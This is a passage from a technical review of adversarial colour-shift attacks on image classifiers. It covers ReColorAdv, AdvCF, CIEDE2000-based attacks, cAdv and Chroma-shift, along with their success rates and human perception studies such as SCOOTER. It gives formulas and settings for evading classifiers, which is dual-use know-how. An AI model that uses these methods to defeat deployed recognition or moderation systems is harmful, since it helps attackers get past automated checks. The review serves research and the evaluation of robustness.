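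Call the bright pixel x₂. Darken the whole image by the factor 1 − ε₂, then add ε₁ to the first pixel only. The result is

((1 − ε₂)x₁ + ε₁, (1 − ε₂)x₂, …, (1 − ε₂)xₙ)

Separate changes cannot produce this image, because the second pixel has moved by ε₂x₂, which is more than ε₁. A single factor cannot produce it either, because the second pixel requires c = 1 − ε₂, and that factor gives the wrong value for the first pixel when ε₁ is not zero, as is the case here.

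For example, two pixels might both have the value 0.5, with ε₁ = 0.03 and ε₂ = 0.2. Darkening lowers both to 0.40, and a separate change then raises the first to 0.43. Separate changes alone could not produce this result, because the second pixel has moved by 0.10, more than three times their limit ε₁. A single darkening factor could not produce it either, because it would leave the two pixels equal.

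That last step extends the argument to ReColorAdv's much more flexible map. The map must give two pixels of the same colour the same new colour, but a small separate change can make them different. If the colour map also has the larger limit, and the colours have room to move, the combination again reaches new images.

The theorem concerns which images the attack can reach, and does not guarantee that any of the newly reachable ones fools a classifier. Combining colour and pixel changes did not help against the undefended ResNet-32, because pixel changes alone had already reduced its accuracy to zero. The combination helps only against retrained models. In those experiments, the attack optimises the colour parameters and the pixel changes together.

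### AdvCF's curve

Photo-editing software has long offered a curves tool, in which the user draws a line that maps each old value of a channel to a new one, for instance to lift the shadows or take some blue out of the highlights. *Exposure* (2017), a system for automatic retouching, needed a version of this tool with usable derivatives. It builds the curve from straight pieces that never slope downwards, and reports that eight pieces are enough for typical curves because professional adjustments are subtle.

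Zhao, Liu and Larson turned this retouching curve into an attack, Adversarial Color Enhancement or ACE, and then revised it as AdvCF. The curve has K pieces of equal width, with one parameter per piece. For a colour value x in the k-th piece, the new value is

F_θ(x) = (θ₁ + … + θₖ₋₁)/S + (Kx − (k − 1)) · θₖ/S, where S = θ₁ + … + θ_K

The first term is the curve's height at the start of the piece, and the second is its rise within the piece. The slope of piece k is Kθₖ/S. If all the parameters are equal, every slope is 1 and the image stays the same.

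Suppose K is 4 and the parameters are 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their sum is 1.25, so the pieces rise by 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. An input value of 0.6 lies in the third piece, which begins at an input of 0.5 and an output of 0.4. Its new value is 0.4 + (4 × 0.6 − 2) × 0.4 = 0.56. The slope is 1.6 in the third piece and 0.8 everywhere else, so contrast increases among fairly bright values and decreases among the rest.

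Dividing by S makes the curve always run from 0 to 1, so the result never needs clipping, and pure black and pure white never change. It also means that making one piece steeper flattens all the others. No piece slopes downwards, so a value that was higher than another in the same channel cannot end up lower. ReColorAdv, by contrast, needs a penalty to discourage such reversals.

### K parameters or 3K?

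The papers differ on how many parameters the attack adjusts. Zhao and colleagues give the number for ACE as "K in total", and the AdvCF algorithm also starts from a list of K equal numbers. With K = 64, that would be 64 parameters, with red, green and blue sharing one curve. But the AdvCF paper also says the three channels are "processed independently", and so does Zhao (2020), in *Fooling Blind Image Quality Assessment by Optimizing a Human-Understandable Color Filter*.

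K is best read as the number of parameters per channel, which gives 3K in total, or 192 for K = 64 and 24 for K = 8. *Exposure* refers to the parameters of "the (red) curve", which implies a separate curve for each channel. "Independently" could also describe one shared curve that handles each channel without looking at the others, but a shared curve would change a grey pixel's three equal values in the same way and leave it grey. The attack could then never give a grey road a warm tint, and it could hardly imitate the tinted Instagram styles that Zhao and colleagues use as targets in one variant.

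### From ACE's penalty to AdvCF's bound

ACE requires the parameters to add up to 1 and discourages large changes with a penalty:

minimise margin loss + λ · Σ (θᵢ − 1/K)²

Zhao and colleagues use K = 64 and λ = 5, and run Adam for up to 500 steps. For a single curve, doubling half of the slopes and flattening the other half adds only 0.08 to the loss, which is small next to a typical gap between logits. Putting the curve's entire rise into one piece, which would turn the channel almost into two tones, adds 4.9. The penalty therefore allows many moderate changes but prevents extreme ones. With λ = 0 the colours could become unrealistic, and with λ = 10 the attack was weaker.

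AdvCF replaces the penalty with a hard bound ε on the parameters. It uses the loop from the previous section and starts with every parameter at 1/K. If g is the gradient of the margin loss with respect to the parameters, each step replaces θ with

θ − α · g/‖g‖

where α is the step size. The attack then clips every parameter to the range from 1/K to ε/K.

Only the ratios between the parameters matter, so even though no parameter can go below its starting value, raising all the others has the same effect as lowering one. The bound therefore means that the steepest piece in a channel can be at most ε times as steep as the flattest. Zhao states the bound similarly, as a ratio to the starting value.

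With ε = 1, nothing can change. With the main setting of ε = 16, the curve can move a great deal. The largest possible shift comes from making the first fifth of the curve as steep as allowed and the rest as flat as allowed, which sends a value of 0.2 to about 0.8. In general, the largest shift is

(√ε − 1)/(√ε + 1)

as long as K is large enough to place the bend in the right spot. That gives 0.33 for ε = 4, 0.48 for ε = 8 and 0.60 for ε = 16, whereas ReColorAdv's RGB version allows 0.1. Zhao and colleagues argue that their bound need not be tight because the curve keeps colours uniform even when the change is large.

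The steps are also large. In the main tests, the step size α is 1, and each parameter can range only from about 0.016 to 0.25. A step of length 1 spread over 192 parameters moves each by about 0.07 on average, nearly a third of that range, so a few steps can take the curves from no change to the limit the bound allows.

### The effects of K and ε

Raising ε makes AdvCF stronger, but the colours of the successful images become visibly more extreme. Dividing the colour curve into more pieces (a larger K) also strengthens the attack but takes longer to compute. When Zhao and colleagues used K = 8 instead of 64, they saved 25% of the time and lost 15% of the success rate. A curve with few pieces treats wide ranges of values alike, so it suffers from the same cancellation as a uniform shift. A large ε is therefore of little use if the pieces are too wide. When Zhao and colleagues sampled the parameters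 at random instead of optimising them with gradients, extra pieces made the search worse.

The benefit of more pieces seems to level off. Zhao used the same curve against a network that rates the quality of photographs, with 20 steps and 550 test images. At K = 64, raising ε from 16 to 32 cut the network's accuracy from 48.0% to 33.3%. With ε at 16, raising K from 64 to 256 slightly increased accuracy, to 50.0%. This comparison supports Zhao's claim that larger values of both settings strengthen the attack only for ε. Twenty steps may have been too few to optimise the 768 parameters at K = 256.

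### Direct attacks with ACE and AdvCF

Both versions of the attack used the same 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and the same five networks. The table gives the attack success rate when the attacker uses the target model's exact gradients.

| Target model | ACE (K = 64, λ = 5) | AdvCF (K = 64, ε = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.3% | 96.8% |
| VGG19 | 98.5% | 95.7% |
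| DenseNet-121 | 98.4% | 94.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 93.2% | 88.7% |

AdvCF is slightly weaker than ACE on every network. AdvCF ran for 100 steps and ACE for up to 500, and AdvCF uses a hard bound where ACE uses a penalty, so the results don't show which of these differences made AdvCF weaker. Inception-V3 is the most resistant to both attacks. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because of its elaborate architecture, which processes each part of the image at several scales.

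In the AdvCF tests, ReColorAdv fooled Inception-V3 on 90.0% of the images and AdvCF on 88.7%. Zhao and colleagues had set ReColorAdv's CIELUV limit to 0.18, three times the original, so that both attacks would do about equally well on networks they were not optimised for. The similar rates therefore do not show that the attacks are equally strong when their colour changes are equally visible. On a single graphics processor, ReColorAdv took 15 seconds per image and AdvCF took 12. Processing images in batches of 25 cut AdvCF's time to about one second per image.

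In the earlier ACE tests, the most affected colour value changed by 97 of the 255 steps under ReColorAdv, with its larger limit of 51/255, and by 46 under ACE. The L2 distances were similar, though, at 47.5 and 40.6. ACE thus makes moderate changes over large areas, while ReColorAdv concentrates more of its change on particular colours.

Large colour changes alone are not enough to fool a network. Two popular Instagram filters, Nashville and Toaster, lowered a classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 86.2% and 87.8% respectively. Zhao and colleagues then added a term to AdvCF's loss that pulls the image towards one of these styles. The resulting gradient-optimised images looked similar to the filtered ones, but accuracy fell to 8.7% with the Nashville style and 8.5% with Toaster.

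AdvCF also fooled four networks that recognise scenes, such as bedrooms or churches, on 98.0% to 99.8% of 600 photographs. Zhao and colleagues think scenes are easier targets because they have many elements in common, which makes the networks less confident.

AdvCF does much worse against a network that rates how attractive photographs are. The versions guided by the two Instagram styles made the network downgrade only 25.6% and 39.3% of 1,000 highly rated pictures, while pixel-by-pixel attacks succeeded on all of them. Such a network has presumably learned how ordinary colour changes should affect the score. But guiding the attack towards an attractive style also hinders it here, because a picture that looks better should receive a higher score.

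### What each map can and cannot do

In ReColorAdv, a channel's new value can depend on the other two channels. An orange pixel, (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), and a pink one, (0.9, 0.5, 0.7), have the same red value, so AdvCF must give them the same new red value. ReColorAdv can make the orange redder and the pink less red, because the two colours lie in different parts of its grid. It can also turn black into dark blue, while AdvCF leaves pure black unchanged.

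AdvCF can make much larger changes than ReColorAdv and vary them more finely within a channel. Each of the 64 pieces of an AdvCF curve covers 4 of the channel's 255 steps, while the points of ReColorAdv's RGB grid are more than 10 steps apart. AdvCF may therefore separate two similar shades of red that ReColorAdv would have to change in almost the same way.

Mixing channels seems to add little to the attack in RGB. When Laidlaw and Feizi replaced the grid with a separate function for each channel, accuracy after the attack was only 1.1 percentage points higher. Unlike AdvCF's curves, these functions could slope downwards, and their limits were different, but the result suggests that AdvCF loses little by treating the channels separately. On CIFAR-10, AdvCF with ε = 8 cut a network's accuracy from 95.6% to 7.1%. ReColorAdv cut the same network's accuracy to 0.2%, though the limits were again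 not comparable.

Zhao and colleagues present AdvCF as an attack that people can interpret. A person can look at its three curves, see that the attack has, for example, brightened the dark greens, and reproduce the effect in ordinary editing software. ReColorAdv's map has 15,625 grid points, too many for anyone to read in the same way. The map is still easy to apply, and film editors routinely recolour footage with three-dimensional tables of this kind.

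The main difference between AdvCF and ReColorAdv is ReColorAdv's smoothness penalty. With AdvCF, ε alone determines which curves are allowed, so they are known in advance. With ReColorAdv, the smoothness of the final map depends on how the penalty and the margin loss balance for each image, which makes it harder to study systematically how a network's errors grow with the permitted change. Zhao and colleagues see AdvCF's main novelty as its "explicit" space of colour changes, meaning that the attacker adjusts and limits the same numbers, while ReColorAdv adjusts a grid and limits pixels. This contrast is weaker than they suggest, because Laidlaw and Feizi define their limit on the grid points, and pixels obey it only as a consequence.

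The simpler map doesn't clearly make the images look better. In a user study, people preferred ReColorAdv's recoloured images about two times out of three.

### From one rule per image to one per pixel

In *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, Chen, Wang and Chen (2020) use one formula to cover attacks ranging from a single simple rule to a separate change for every pixel. They multiply a pixel's three colour values p by a 3 × 3 matrix A and add three numbers b, so the new colour is Ap + b when colour values run from 0 to 1. This rule has 12 parameters. It includes a uniform shift (changing only b) and a change of contrast (multiplying all of A's diagonal entries by one factor). Unlike AdvCF's curves, it can mix the channels, but it applies the same linear rule to shadows and highlights.

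Dividing the image into segments, each with its own matrix, makes the attack more flexible. Each segment contains the pixels closest to one of 8 or 16 fixed colours, such as red, yellow and navy. With 16 segments, the attack has 192 parameters, as many as AdvCF. If every pixel were its own segment, the matrices would be unnecessary, because adding three numbers to each pixel can already produce any image. The attack would then be an ordinary pixel-by-pixel one.

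Chen and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They made the task harder by choosing in advance which wrong label the classifier should output. They measured image quality with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. Their loss falls as SSIM rises, while a margin term pushes the image towards the chosen label.

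| Colour rules | Parameters | Mean similarity, CIFAR-10 | Mean similarity, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole image | 12 | 0.848 | 0.635 |
| One for each of 8 segments | 96 | 0.934 | 0.838 |
| One for each of 16 segments | 192 | 0.941 | 0.842 |

Even a single linear rule could produce the chosen wrong labels, but often only with changes that spoiled the image. Using eight segments improved image quality considerably, while using sixteen improved it very little further. The digit images were degraded most, which Chen and colleagues attribute to their few colours and simple shapes. When a digit of one colour sits on a plain background, a colour rule can change only those two colours, not the outline.

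Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, test only untargeted attacks because they consider targeted ones hard to achieve with colour changes. The results are compatible because Chen and colleagues attacked small images with ten possible labels, and their CIFAR-10 network was only 78% accurate before the attack. They also ran up to 10,000 steps at a time, a hundred times as many as AdvCF uses.

Their attack still applies one colour map to the whole image, because its segments depend only on colour. Two pixels of the same colour always fall into the same segment and receive the same change, wherever they are. But at the border between two segments, nearly identical colours can change in different directions. If one orange falls into the red segment and a very similar one into the yellow, the attack may draw a visible line across a smooth surface. ReColorAdv avoids such breaks by interpolating between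 colour changes.

Dividing an image by object allows more than one colour map. In an extension of ACE, Zhao and colleagues use a separate network to outline the objects in a picture, then fit different curves to each. In a photograph of a cat on a blanket, they keep the cat's colours nearly constant and let the blanket's vary, because blankets come in all colours. Two pixels of the same brown can therefore change differently if one belongs to the cat and the other to the blanket. The attacker can change colours more freely where viewers are least likely to object, but the method depends on accurate outlines.

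### Tests on newer classifiers

Nearly all of these direct results date from 2019 and 2020, and the networks in the ImageNet tests are older still, from AlexNet in 2012 to DenseNet in 2017. ReColorAdv is still used as a test. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) include it among twelve types of attack, at the original limit of 0.06 and in a stricter test at 0.08. They use familiar residual networks, a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 for a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They study how to train such networks to resist attacks, so their results provide little evidence of how an ordinary modern classifier would fare.

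*TRAIL* (2025) addresses that question more directly. It compares a new attack with seven earlier ones, including ReColorAdv, on convolutional networks and on vision transformers, a newer architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It covers direct attacks but focuses on transfer to other models. Neither 2025 study includes AdvCF, so its success rates of 88.7% to 99.5% are still results for networks from the 2010s.

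## Keeping the recoloured image natural

The limits that ReColorAdv and AdvCF place on the colour map don't guarantee a natural-looking picture. A slight green tint can look wrong on a face, while a much stronger one may look natural on a painted wall. Other attacks therefore use a model of human colour vision, or knowledge of the colours that objects usually have.

### Invisible changes and unsuspicious ones

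Some attacks aim for an image that people cannot tell from the original, even side by side, while others allow a visible change as long as the picture looks ordinary on its own. Zhao and colleagues, who designed AdvCF with the second aim, argue that people who see an adversarial image usually have no original to compare it with. If an attack turns a kitchen wall from cream to pale green, for example, a person who has never seen the kitchen has no reason to be suspicious.

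An attacker can try to make a colour change invisible or just unsuspicious, and the best method depends on which. An invisible change has to be small everywhere, so the attacker gains most by choosing it separately for each pixel. A change that only has to avoid suspicion can be large, but it must treat each object consistently, because a blotchy wall looks wrong even to someone who doesn't know the wall's real colour. Researchers can measure invisibility by asking people whether two pictures are the same. Showing people one picture and asking whether someone has edited it comes closer to measuring suspicion.

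### CIEDE2000: a distance fitted to human judgements

To make a colour change invisible, an attacker needs a measure of how noticeable it is to people. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) shows that RGB distance is a poor measure of this. The researchers took a plain patch of bright green, (15, 240, 15) on the 255-step scale, and added random noise of up to 15 steps to its green channel. The noise was visible, but when they added identical noise to the blue channel instead, the patch looked unchanged, even though the RGB distance was the same.

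They replaced RGB distance with CIEDE2000, a standard CIE formula for the difference between two colours. It describes each colour by its lightness L, its chroma C (the distance from grey) and its hue H. In ordinary use, the difference is

ΔE = √[ (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R · (ΔC/S_C) · (ΔH/S_H) ]

The three divisors S and the factor R depend on the colours being compared, and colour scientists fitted them to large studies of human judgements. The divisor for chroma, for example, is 1 + 0.045C, so a chroma difference of 5 counts as 2.6 between two dull colours with chroma about 20, but only 0.9 between two very vivid ones with chroma about 100. R corrects the formula mainly for blues.

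*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for interpreting colour-difference values. People can't see a difference below 1, can see one between 1 and 2 if they look closely, and can see one between 2 and 10 at a glance. Above 10, they regard the colours as different.

A simpler option is Euclidean distance in CIELAB, which *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses because it adds very little computation. Zhao, Liu and Larson consider it a poorer match to human colour perception than CIEDE2000.

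### PerC-C&W and PerC-AL

CIEDE2000 compares two colours, but an attack needs one number for the whole image. Zhao, Liu and Larson compute ΔE at every pixel and take the square root of the sum of the squares, which they call C2. Their first attack, PerC-C&W, is the Carlini and Wagner attack with C2 in place of the L2 distance in RGB:

minimise C2(x, x′) + c · margin loss(x′)

The gradient of C2 directs the changes to places where people are least likely to notice them, such as vivid, smooth areas. Like the original, the attack has to search for a suitable c for each image.

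Their second attack, PerC-AL (for "alternating loss"), avoids the search by never adding the two terms together. At each step, it does the following:

1. If the image does not yet fool the model, move it a set distance in the direction that most improves the classification loss from the attacker's point of view.
2. If the image already fools the model, move it in the direction that most reduces C2.
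3. Clip the values to the valid range and round them to whole steps of an image file.

The attack moves the image back and forth across the boundary between right and wrong labels in shrinking steps, and keeps the successful version with the lowest C2. Because it rounds the pixel values at every step, the final image still fools the classifier after the attacker saves it.

Zhao, Liu and Larson attacked Inception-V3 on 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, with a wrong label chosen in advance for each. Every attack in the table succeeded on every image. DDN is a fast attack that minimises the L2 distance in RGB. The last column is C2 divided by 299, which gives the root mean square ΔE per pixel.

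| Attack | L2 distance in RGB | Largest change, in 255ths | C2 | ΔE per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114.4 | 0.38 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.6 | 111.7 | 0.37 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.6 | 67.8 | 0.23 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.0 | 57.1 | 0.19 |

PerC-AL's largest change is twice as big as that of Carlini and Wagner's attack, but its perceptual difference (C2) is only half as big. It also needs much less computation than PerC-C&W. After 100 steps it reached a C2 of 69.5, about the same as PerC-C&W reached with nine rounds of 1,000 steps.

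All four averages, however, are well below the rule-of-thumb threshold for what people can see. An average can hide a few visible patches, but the choice of distance may make little difference for changes this small, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They see more need for a perceptual colour distance when the attacker wants the model to be confidently wrong. When they required the wrong label's logit to exceed the correct one's by 40, the average ΔE per pixel rose to 0.81 for Carlini and Wagner and 0.39 for PerC-AL.

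There is little evidence that the images look better. PerC-AL minimises C2, so a low C2 shows that the optimisation works but doesn't show that viewers notice the changes less. Zhao, Liu and Larson print example images but report no test with viewers. They concede that neither their attacks nor the RGB ones do well on smooth areas of weak colour, such as a grey sky, which fits the formula's stricter treatment of dull colours. In a variant, they multiply each pixel's ΔE by a factor that shrinks where neighbouring pixels vary a lot, which moves the changes from smooth areas to textured ones.

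Both attacks are colour-shift attacks only in a broad sense, because they have no colour map and can change two pixels of the same blue in opposite directions. They share with ReColorAdv and AdvCF the idea that a limit on colour change should follow human vision.

Rony and colleagues later built ALMA, a general attack that can minimise CIEDE2000 or several other distances. It adjusts the weight on fooling the model at every step, raising it while the model still classifies the image correctly and lowering it once the model is fooled, so the attacker does not need to search for c or use an alternating rule.

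### cAdv: colours from a colourisation network

A recoloured image can also look natural when its colours differ greatly from the original's, as when a red umbrella becomes blue. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) use this fact in an attack called cAdv, which takes its colours from a neural network that other researchers had trained to colour black-and-white photographs.

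The colourisation network fills in the two colour channels for the whole picture from three inputs. The first is the photograph's lightness channel in CIELAB, which cAdv never changes, so outlines and shading survive. The second is a set of colour hints, which give the colours of particular spots, and the third is a mask that marks where those spots are.

cAdv adjusts the hints and the mask, which take the place of the colour parameters θ:

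minimise over hints and mask: cross-entropy( F( C(lightness, hints, mask) ), target label )

Here C is the colourisation network and F is the target model. The attacker backpropagates through both networks, so the attack needs the weights of both. C is the attacker's own copy of a public model, so only F's weights are hard to obtain. The mask is nominally a grid of zeros and ones, but the optimiser presumably treats its entries as continuous.

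The colourisation network uses the picture's content, so it can give different new colours to two pixels that started with the same one. This makes cAdv much less constrained than a single colour map. The network's training still constrains it, because the network learned that colours vary smoothly within an object and change at its edges.

### Protecting objects of predictable colour

Even so, a large change looks odd on an object that has only one plausible colour. Bhattad and colleagues reduce this risk by measuring the colourisation network's uncertainty at each pixel. The network assigns a probability p to every possible colour, and the uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p ln p. The entropy is about 0.17 for a road pixel with a 97% chance of being grey and a 1% chance of being each of three other colours, and 1.39 for an umbrella pixel with four equally likely colours.

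The attack first blurs the photograph's colour channels slightly and groups the pixels into eight clusters of similar colour. It then computes the average entropy of each cluster and takes hints, with their true colours, from the k clusters with the lowest averages. The network therefore starts with strong hints that the road is grey and few or none about the umbrella. The road's colour can still change, because the attack then adjusts these same hints.

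Using more hints, or taking them from more clusters, keeps the image closer to the original but gives the attack less freedom to change colours. With 500 hints, however, cAdv often produced unrealistic colours, because the optimiser had to match hundreds of true colours while also fooling the classifier. Bhattad and colleagues settled on 50 hints from four clusters (k = 4).

### Direct attacks with cAdv

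With these settings, cAdv made ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 each choose a specified wrong label for 99.8% of the images, and VGG19 for 100%. The images came from ten clearly different ImageNet classes, and the networks had classified them correctly. Bhattad and colleagues also tried Hosseini and Poovendran's random shifts of hue and saturation, which produced the specified label in only 1.2% of cases.

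cAdv did slightly less well in a test with fewer steps. In their comparison with AdvCF, Zhao and colleagues gave it 100 steps and accepted any wrong label, and it fooled Inception-V3 on 93.0% of 1,000 photographs. In their view, cAdv's targeted images look unnatural, with large colour changes in small areas.

Bhattad and colleagues also tried adjusting the colourisation network's weights instead of its hints. This version was the easiest to optimise, but the network no longer produced realistic colours. The new colours often resembled those of the target class. When the target was "golf cart", a picture of a pretzel turned green all over, probably because most golf carts in the training photographs stand on grass. When the target was "tench", a kind of fish, the grey road under a car turned blue like water, though the car was still easy to see. The effect was weaker in the normal version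 of cAdv, where the hints and the fixed weights limit the colour changes.

In every version, the altered pictures also contained blobs of colour whose edges had no matching change in lightness. Such edges are rare in photographs, where colour and lightness usually change together, and Bhattad and colleagues suggest that the classifiers fail partly because they were not trained on them. cAdv almost inevitably produces these edges because it changes only the colour and keeps the lightness fixed. It is therefore unclear how much of its success comes from colours that suggest another class and how much from the unusual edges.

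### Moving colours instead of replacing them

Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, leave the palette almost alone and move the colours sideways. They convert the image to YUV, which has one brightness channel and two colour channels, and leave the brightness untouched. Each pixel then takes its colour from a nearby position:

new colour at (i, j) = old colour at (i + Δi, j + Δj)

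The attack adjusts two displacements per pixel, Δi and Δj. The displaced position usually falls between pixels, so the attack averages the four nearest ones, which also gives the displacements usable gradients. In a stricter version, every colour must move less than one pixel. The result resembles a slightly misprinted comic, with sharp ink outlines and colours that spill over them.

The free version fooled a ResNet-50 on 98.1% of CIFAR-10 images. On larger photographs, it made Inception-V3 output a specified wrong label 96.1% of the time. The stricter version's success rates were 88.8% and 86.8%. Aydin and colleagues had first removed all images with little colour, nearly 15% of the CIFAR-10 test set and 10% of the photographs, so the rates would be lower on an unfiltered set.

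The rationale for Chroma-shift is that the eye is more sensitive to brightness than to colour, which is also why image and video formats store colour less precisely. Laidlaw and Feizi, who proposed ReColorAdv, assume instead that people notice changes in colour more than in lightness. Both can be right, because the eye is poor at seeing fine detail in colour but good at seeing a tint over a large area. Chroma-shift moves colours very short distances across the image, whereas ReColorAdv can tint a whole sky.

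To test whether viewers noticed, Aydin and colleagues showed 77 people pairs of pictures with no time limit. One picture was always the original. The other was the same picture again, a chroma-shifted version, or the output of stAdv, an older attack that moves brightness and colour together. People judged the two pictures to be the same in

- 87.0% of the identical pairs,
- 77.5% of the chroma-shifted pairs, and
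- 50.5% of the stAdv pairs.

People reported differences in 13% of the identical pairs, so the colour shift raised that rate by only about 9.5 percentage points. This is the best human evidence for any of these attacks that a colour change can be nearly invisible beside the original, but it rests on only ten photographs. The reported total is also inconsistent, since 77 people judging 30 pairs each would give 2,310 answers, not 1,860, and the percentages fit the larger number.

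### Which picture would people share?

Zhao and colleagues asked a question closer to the second aim when they compared AdvCF with three other colour attacks, ReColorAdv, cAdv and ColorFool. ColorFool tries random colours but limits which ones it uses on people, sky, plants and water. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an original photograph and two altered versions, and chose the version they would find more acceptable to share on social media. Zhao and colleagues kept the settings from their success-rate tests, used 222 photographs on which all four attacks had succeeded, and counted only the answers of the 262 most reliable workers.

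People chose AdvCF's images over ColorFool's 60.1% of the time, but over ReColorAdv's only 32.9% and over cAdv's 32.0%. cAdv did best overall, chosen 55.7% of the time over ReColorAdv and 74.0% over ColorFool. AdvCF tended to beat cAdv when AdvCF's new colours suited the scene and to lose when they gave something an impossible colour. AdvCF's curve has no information about what the picture shows, so whether the colours suit the scene is largely a matter of luck.

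Zhao and colleagues attribute ReColorAdv's good results to its tighter limits on colour than on lightness, which make its images look only faded. But the scaling in the ReColorAdv paper makes the limit looser for colour than for lightness, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The smoothness penalty may account for more of the results.

Choices between pairs can only rank the attacks. If all four versions of a photograph looked fake, people would still have to pick one.

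### SCOOTER: showing people one picture at a time

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) measured how real images look in absolute terms, by asking people to rate single pictures, with no original beside them, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each participant rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 adversarial ones in random order, along with six attention checks, such as a picture containing a written instruction to choose a particular answer.

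Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they understood the task by finding the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Of 599 people invited through the recruitment site Prolific, 346 completed the study and passed every check. Their median age was 29, and South Africans were overrepresented. Each person saw the output of only one attack, and each attack had 50 to 74 raters.

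The study covered six attacks, three of which change colour. SemAdv, by Hosseini and Poovendran, shifts hue and saturation at random. The study ran cAdv with its recommended settings. Natural Color Fool, or NCF, recolours each region of a picture with colours that the same kind of region has in a large collection of photographs. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, alter the picture with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators.

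All six attacked the same ResNet-50, which had been trained to withstand small changes to pixels. The test images were 2,966 ImageNet photographs that this network classified correctly and confidently. Fazlija and colleagues had removed any that already looked edited.

SCOOTER reports average ratings, not how often people spotted an altered picture, but each average implies a minimum share of negative ratings ("probably" or "definitely" modified). No rating can be below −2, so an average of −1.67 requires at least 83% of the ratings to be negative. The last column gives this minimum for each attack.

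| Attack | Fooled the network | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, untouched | Judged modified, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 53% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 83% |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 84% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 69% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 25% |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 57% |

People could tell altered pictures from untouched ones for every attack. SemAdv, the simplest colour attack, fooled them more often than the more sophisticated NCF and cAdv, apparently because it tends to produce dull, greyish tints. NCF often spread strong colour over the whole picture, and cAdv left distinct patches. AdvPP's pictures were the hardest to tell from real photographs, and they also made people less sure of the real ones, whose average rating fell to 0.59.

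Fazlija and colleagues count an attack as imperceptible only if the data show that the average ratings for altered and untouched pictures lie within 0.2 points of each other. They require this because a study that finds no difference between two sets of pictures may just have been too small to detect one. They chose the margin by resampling the ratings from their first three studies to see how much the average for untouched photographs varied by chance. No attack passed. Failing the test doesn't by itself prove that a difference exists, but the gaps here range from 1.1 to 2.7 points, which leaves little doubt.

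### Why cAdv passed one test and failed another

Bhattad and colleagues had judged cAdv much more favourably. They showed 598 workers an altered picture and its original for three seconds and asked which was realistic. Workers chose the cAdv version 47.3% of the time with the recommended settings and 42.7% of the time with hints from only one cluster, where 50% would mean that they couldn't tell the two apart.

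Several differences could explain the contrast. Three seconds is a short look, while SCOOTER's participants had no time limit and took about six seconds per picture in the cAdv study. SCOOTER's instructions also made participants suspicious by explaining common kinds of editing, telling them to count unnatural colours as a modification and promising a place on a leaderboard for accuracy. Someone scrolling past the same picture would probably notice less.

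How natural the images look also depends on the target model. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, while the network in SCOOTER had special training that may have forced the attacks to make larger changes. Fazlija and colleagues note that cAdv's colour patches and NCF's strong tints also appear in the original papers' example images, but less prominently. SCOOTER's ratings are therefore best read as a measure of how these attacks look to alert viewers when the target is hard to fool. The study did not include ReColorAdv or AdvCF, and nobody has tested them this way.

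### Success rates that nobody checked by eye

Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers on such attacks either don't assess how the images look or rely on automatic measures of quality. Their results cast doubt on these measures. A combined score from eight of them ranked NCF first, although people found its pictures the most obviously altered. They also compared 15 measures that score an altered picture against its original. The best of these, TOPIQ, correlated with human ratings at 0.46 for SemAdv but at −0.06 for cAdv. CIEDE2000 was not among the 15, so how well C2 predicts such ratings remains unknown.

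A success rate without a human check can therefore greatly overstate how often an attack would go unnoticed. NCF fooled the network on 92.2% of the photographs, but at most 16% of the ratings of its pictures were neutral or better. Multiplying the two suggests that no more than about 14% of its attempts would both fool the network and avoid being judged "modified". For cAdv, the same calculation gives about 5%. The same caution applies to AdvCF's success rates, especially because people preferred cAdv's pictures to AdvCF's.

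A SCOOTER study is affordable, at about £215 per attack, and Fazlija and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, could serve as a first filter for about $5. It marked 89% to 95% of the pictures from the three colour attacks as modified, and wrongly marked only 4% of the untouched pictures as modified or uncertain. It was much less reliable for AdvPP, catching 29% of that attack's pictures.

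A picture that looks edited can still be a successful adversarial colour shift. SCOOTER tested whether people thought a picture was real, not whether they could tell what it showed, and a bird with an odd green tint is still recognisably a bird. The unchecked success rates are therefore still good evidence that classifiers fail on recoloured objects that people would recognise. An attacker may not need the picture to look unedited if software sorts the uploads and nobody looks at them.

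## Why the exact gradient requires access to the model

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers had access to the network they attacked and could differentiate it. The chain rule splits the gradient into a part that an outsider can compute and a part that depends on the model's weights, which an outsider doesn't have.

### Three factors

For a recoloured image x′ = T_θ(x) with logits Z, the chain rule gives

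gradient with respect to θ = (∂loss/∂Z) · (∂Z/∂x′) · (∂x′/∂θ)

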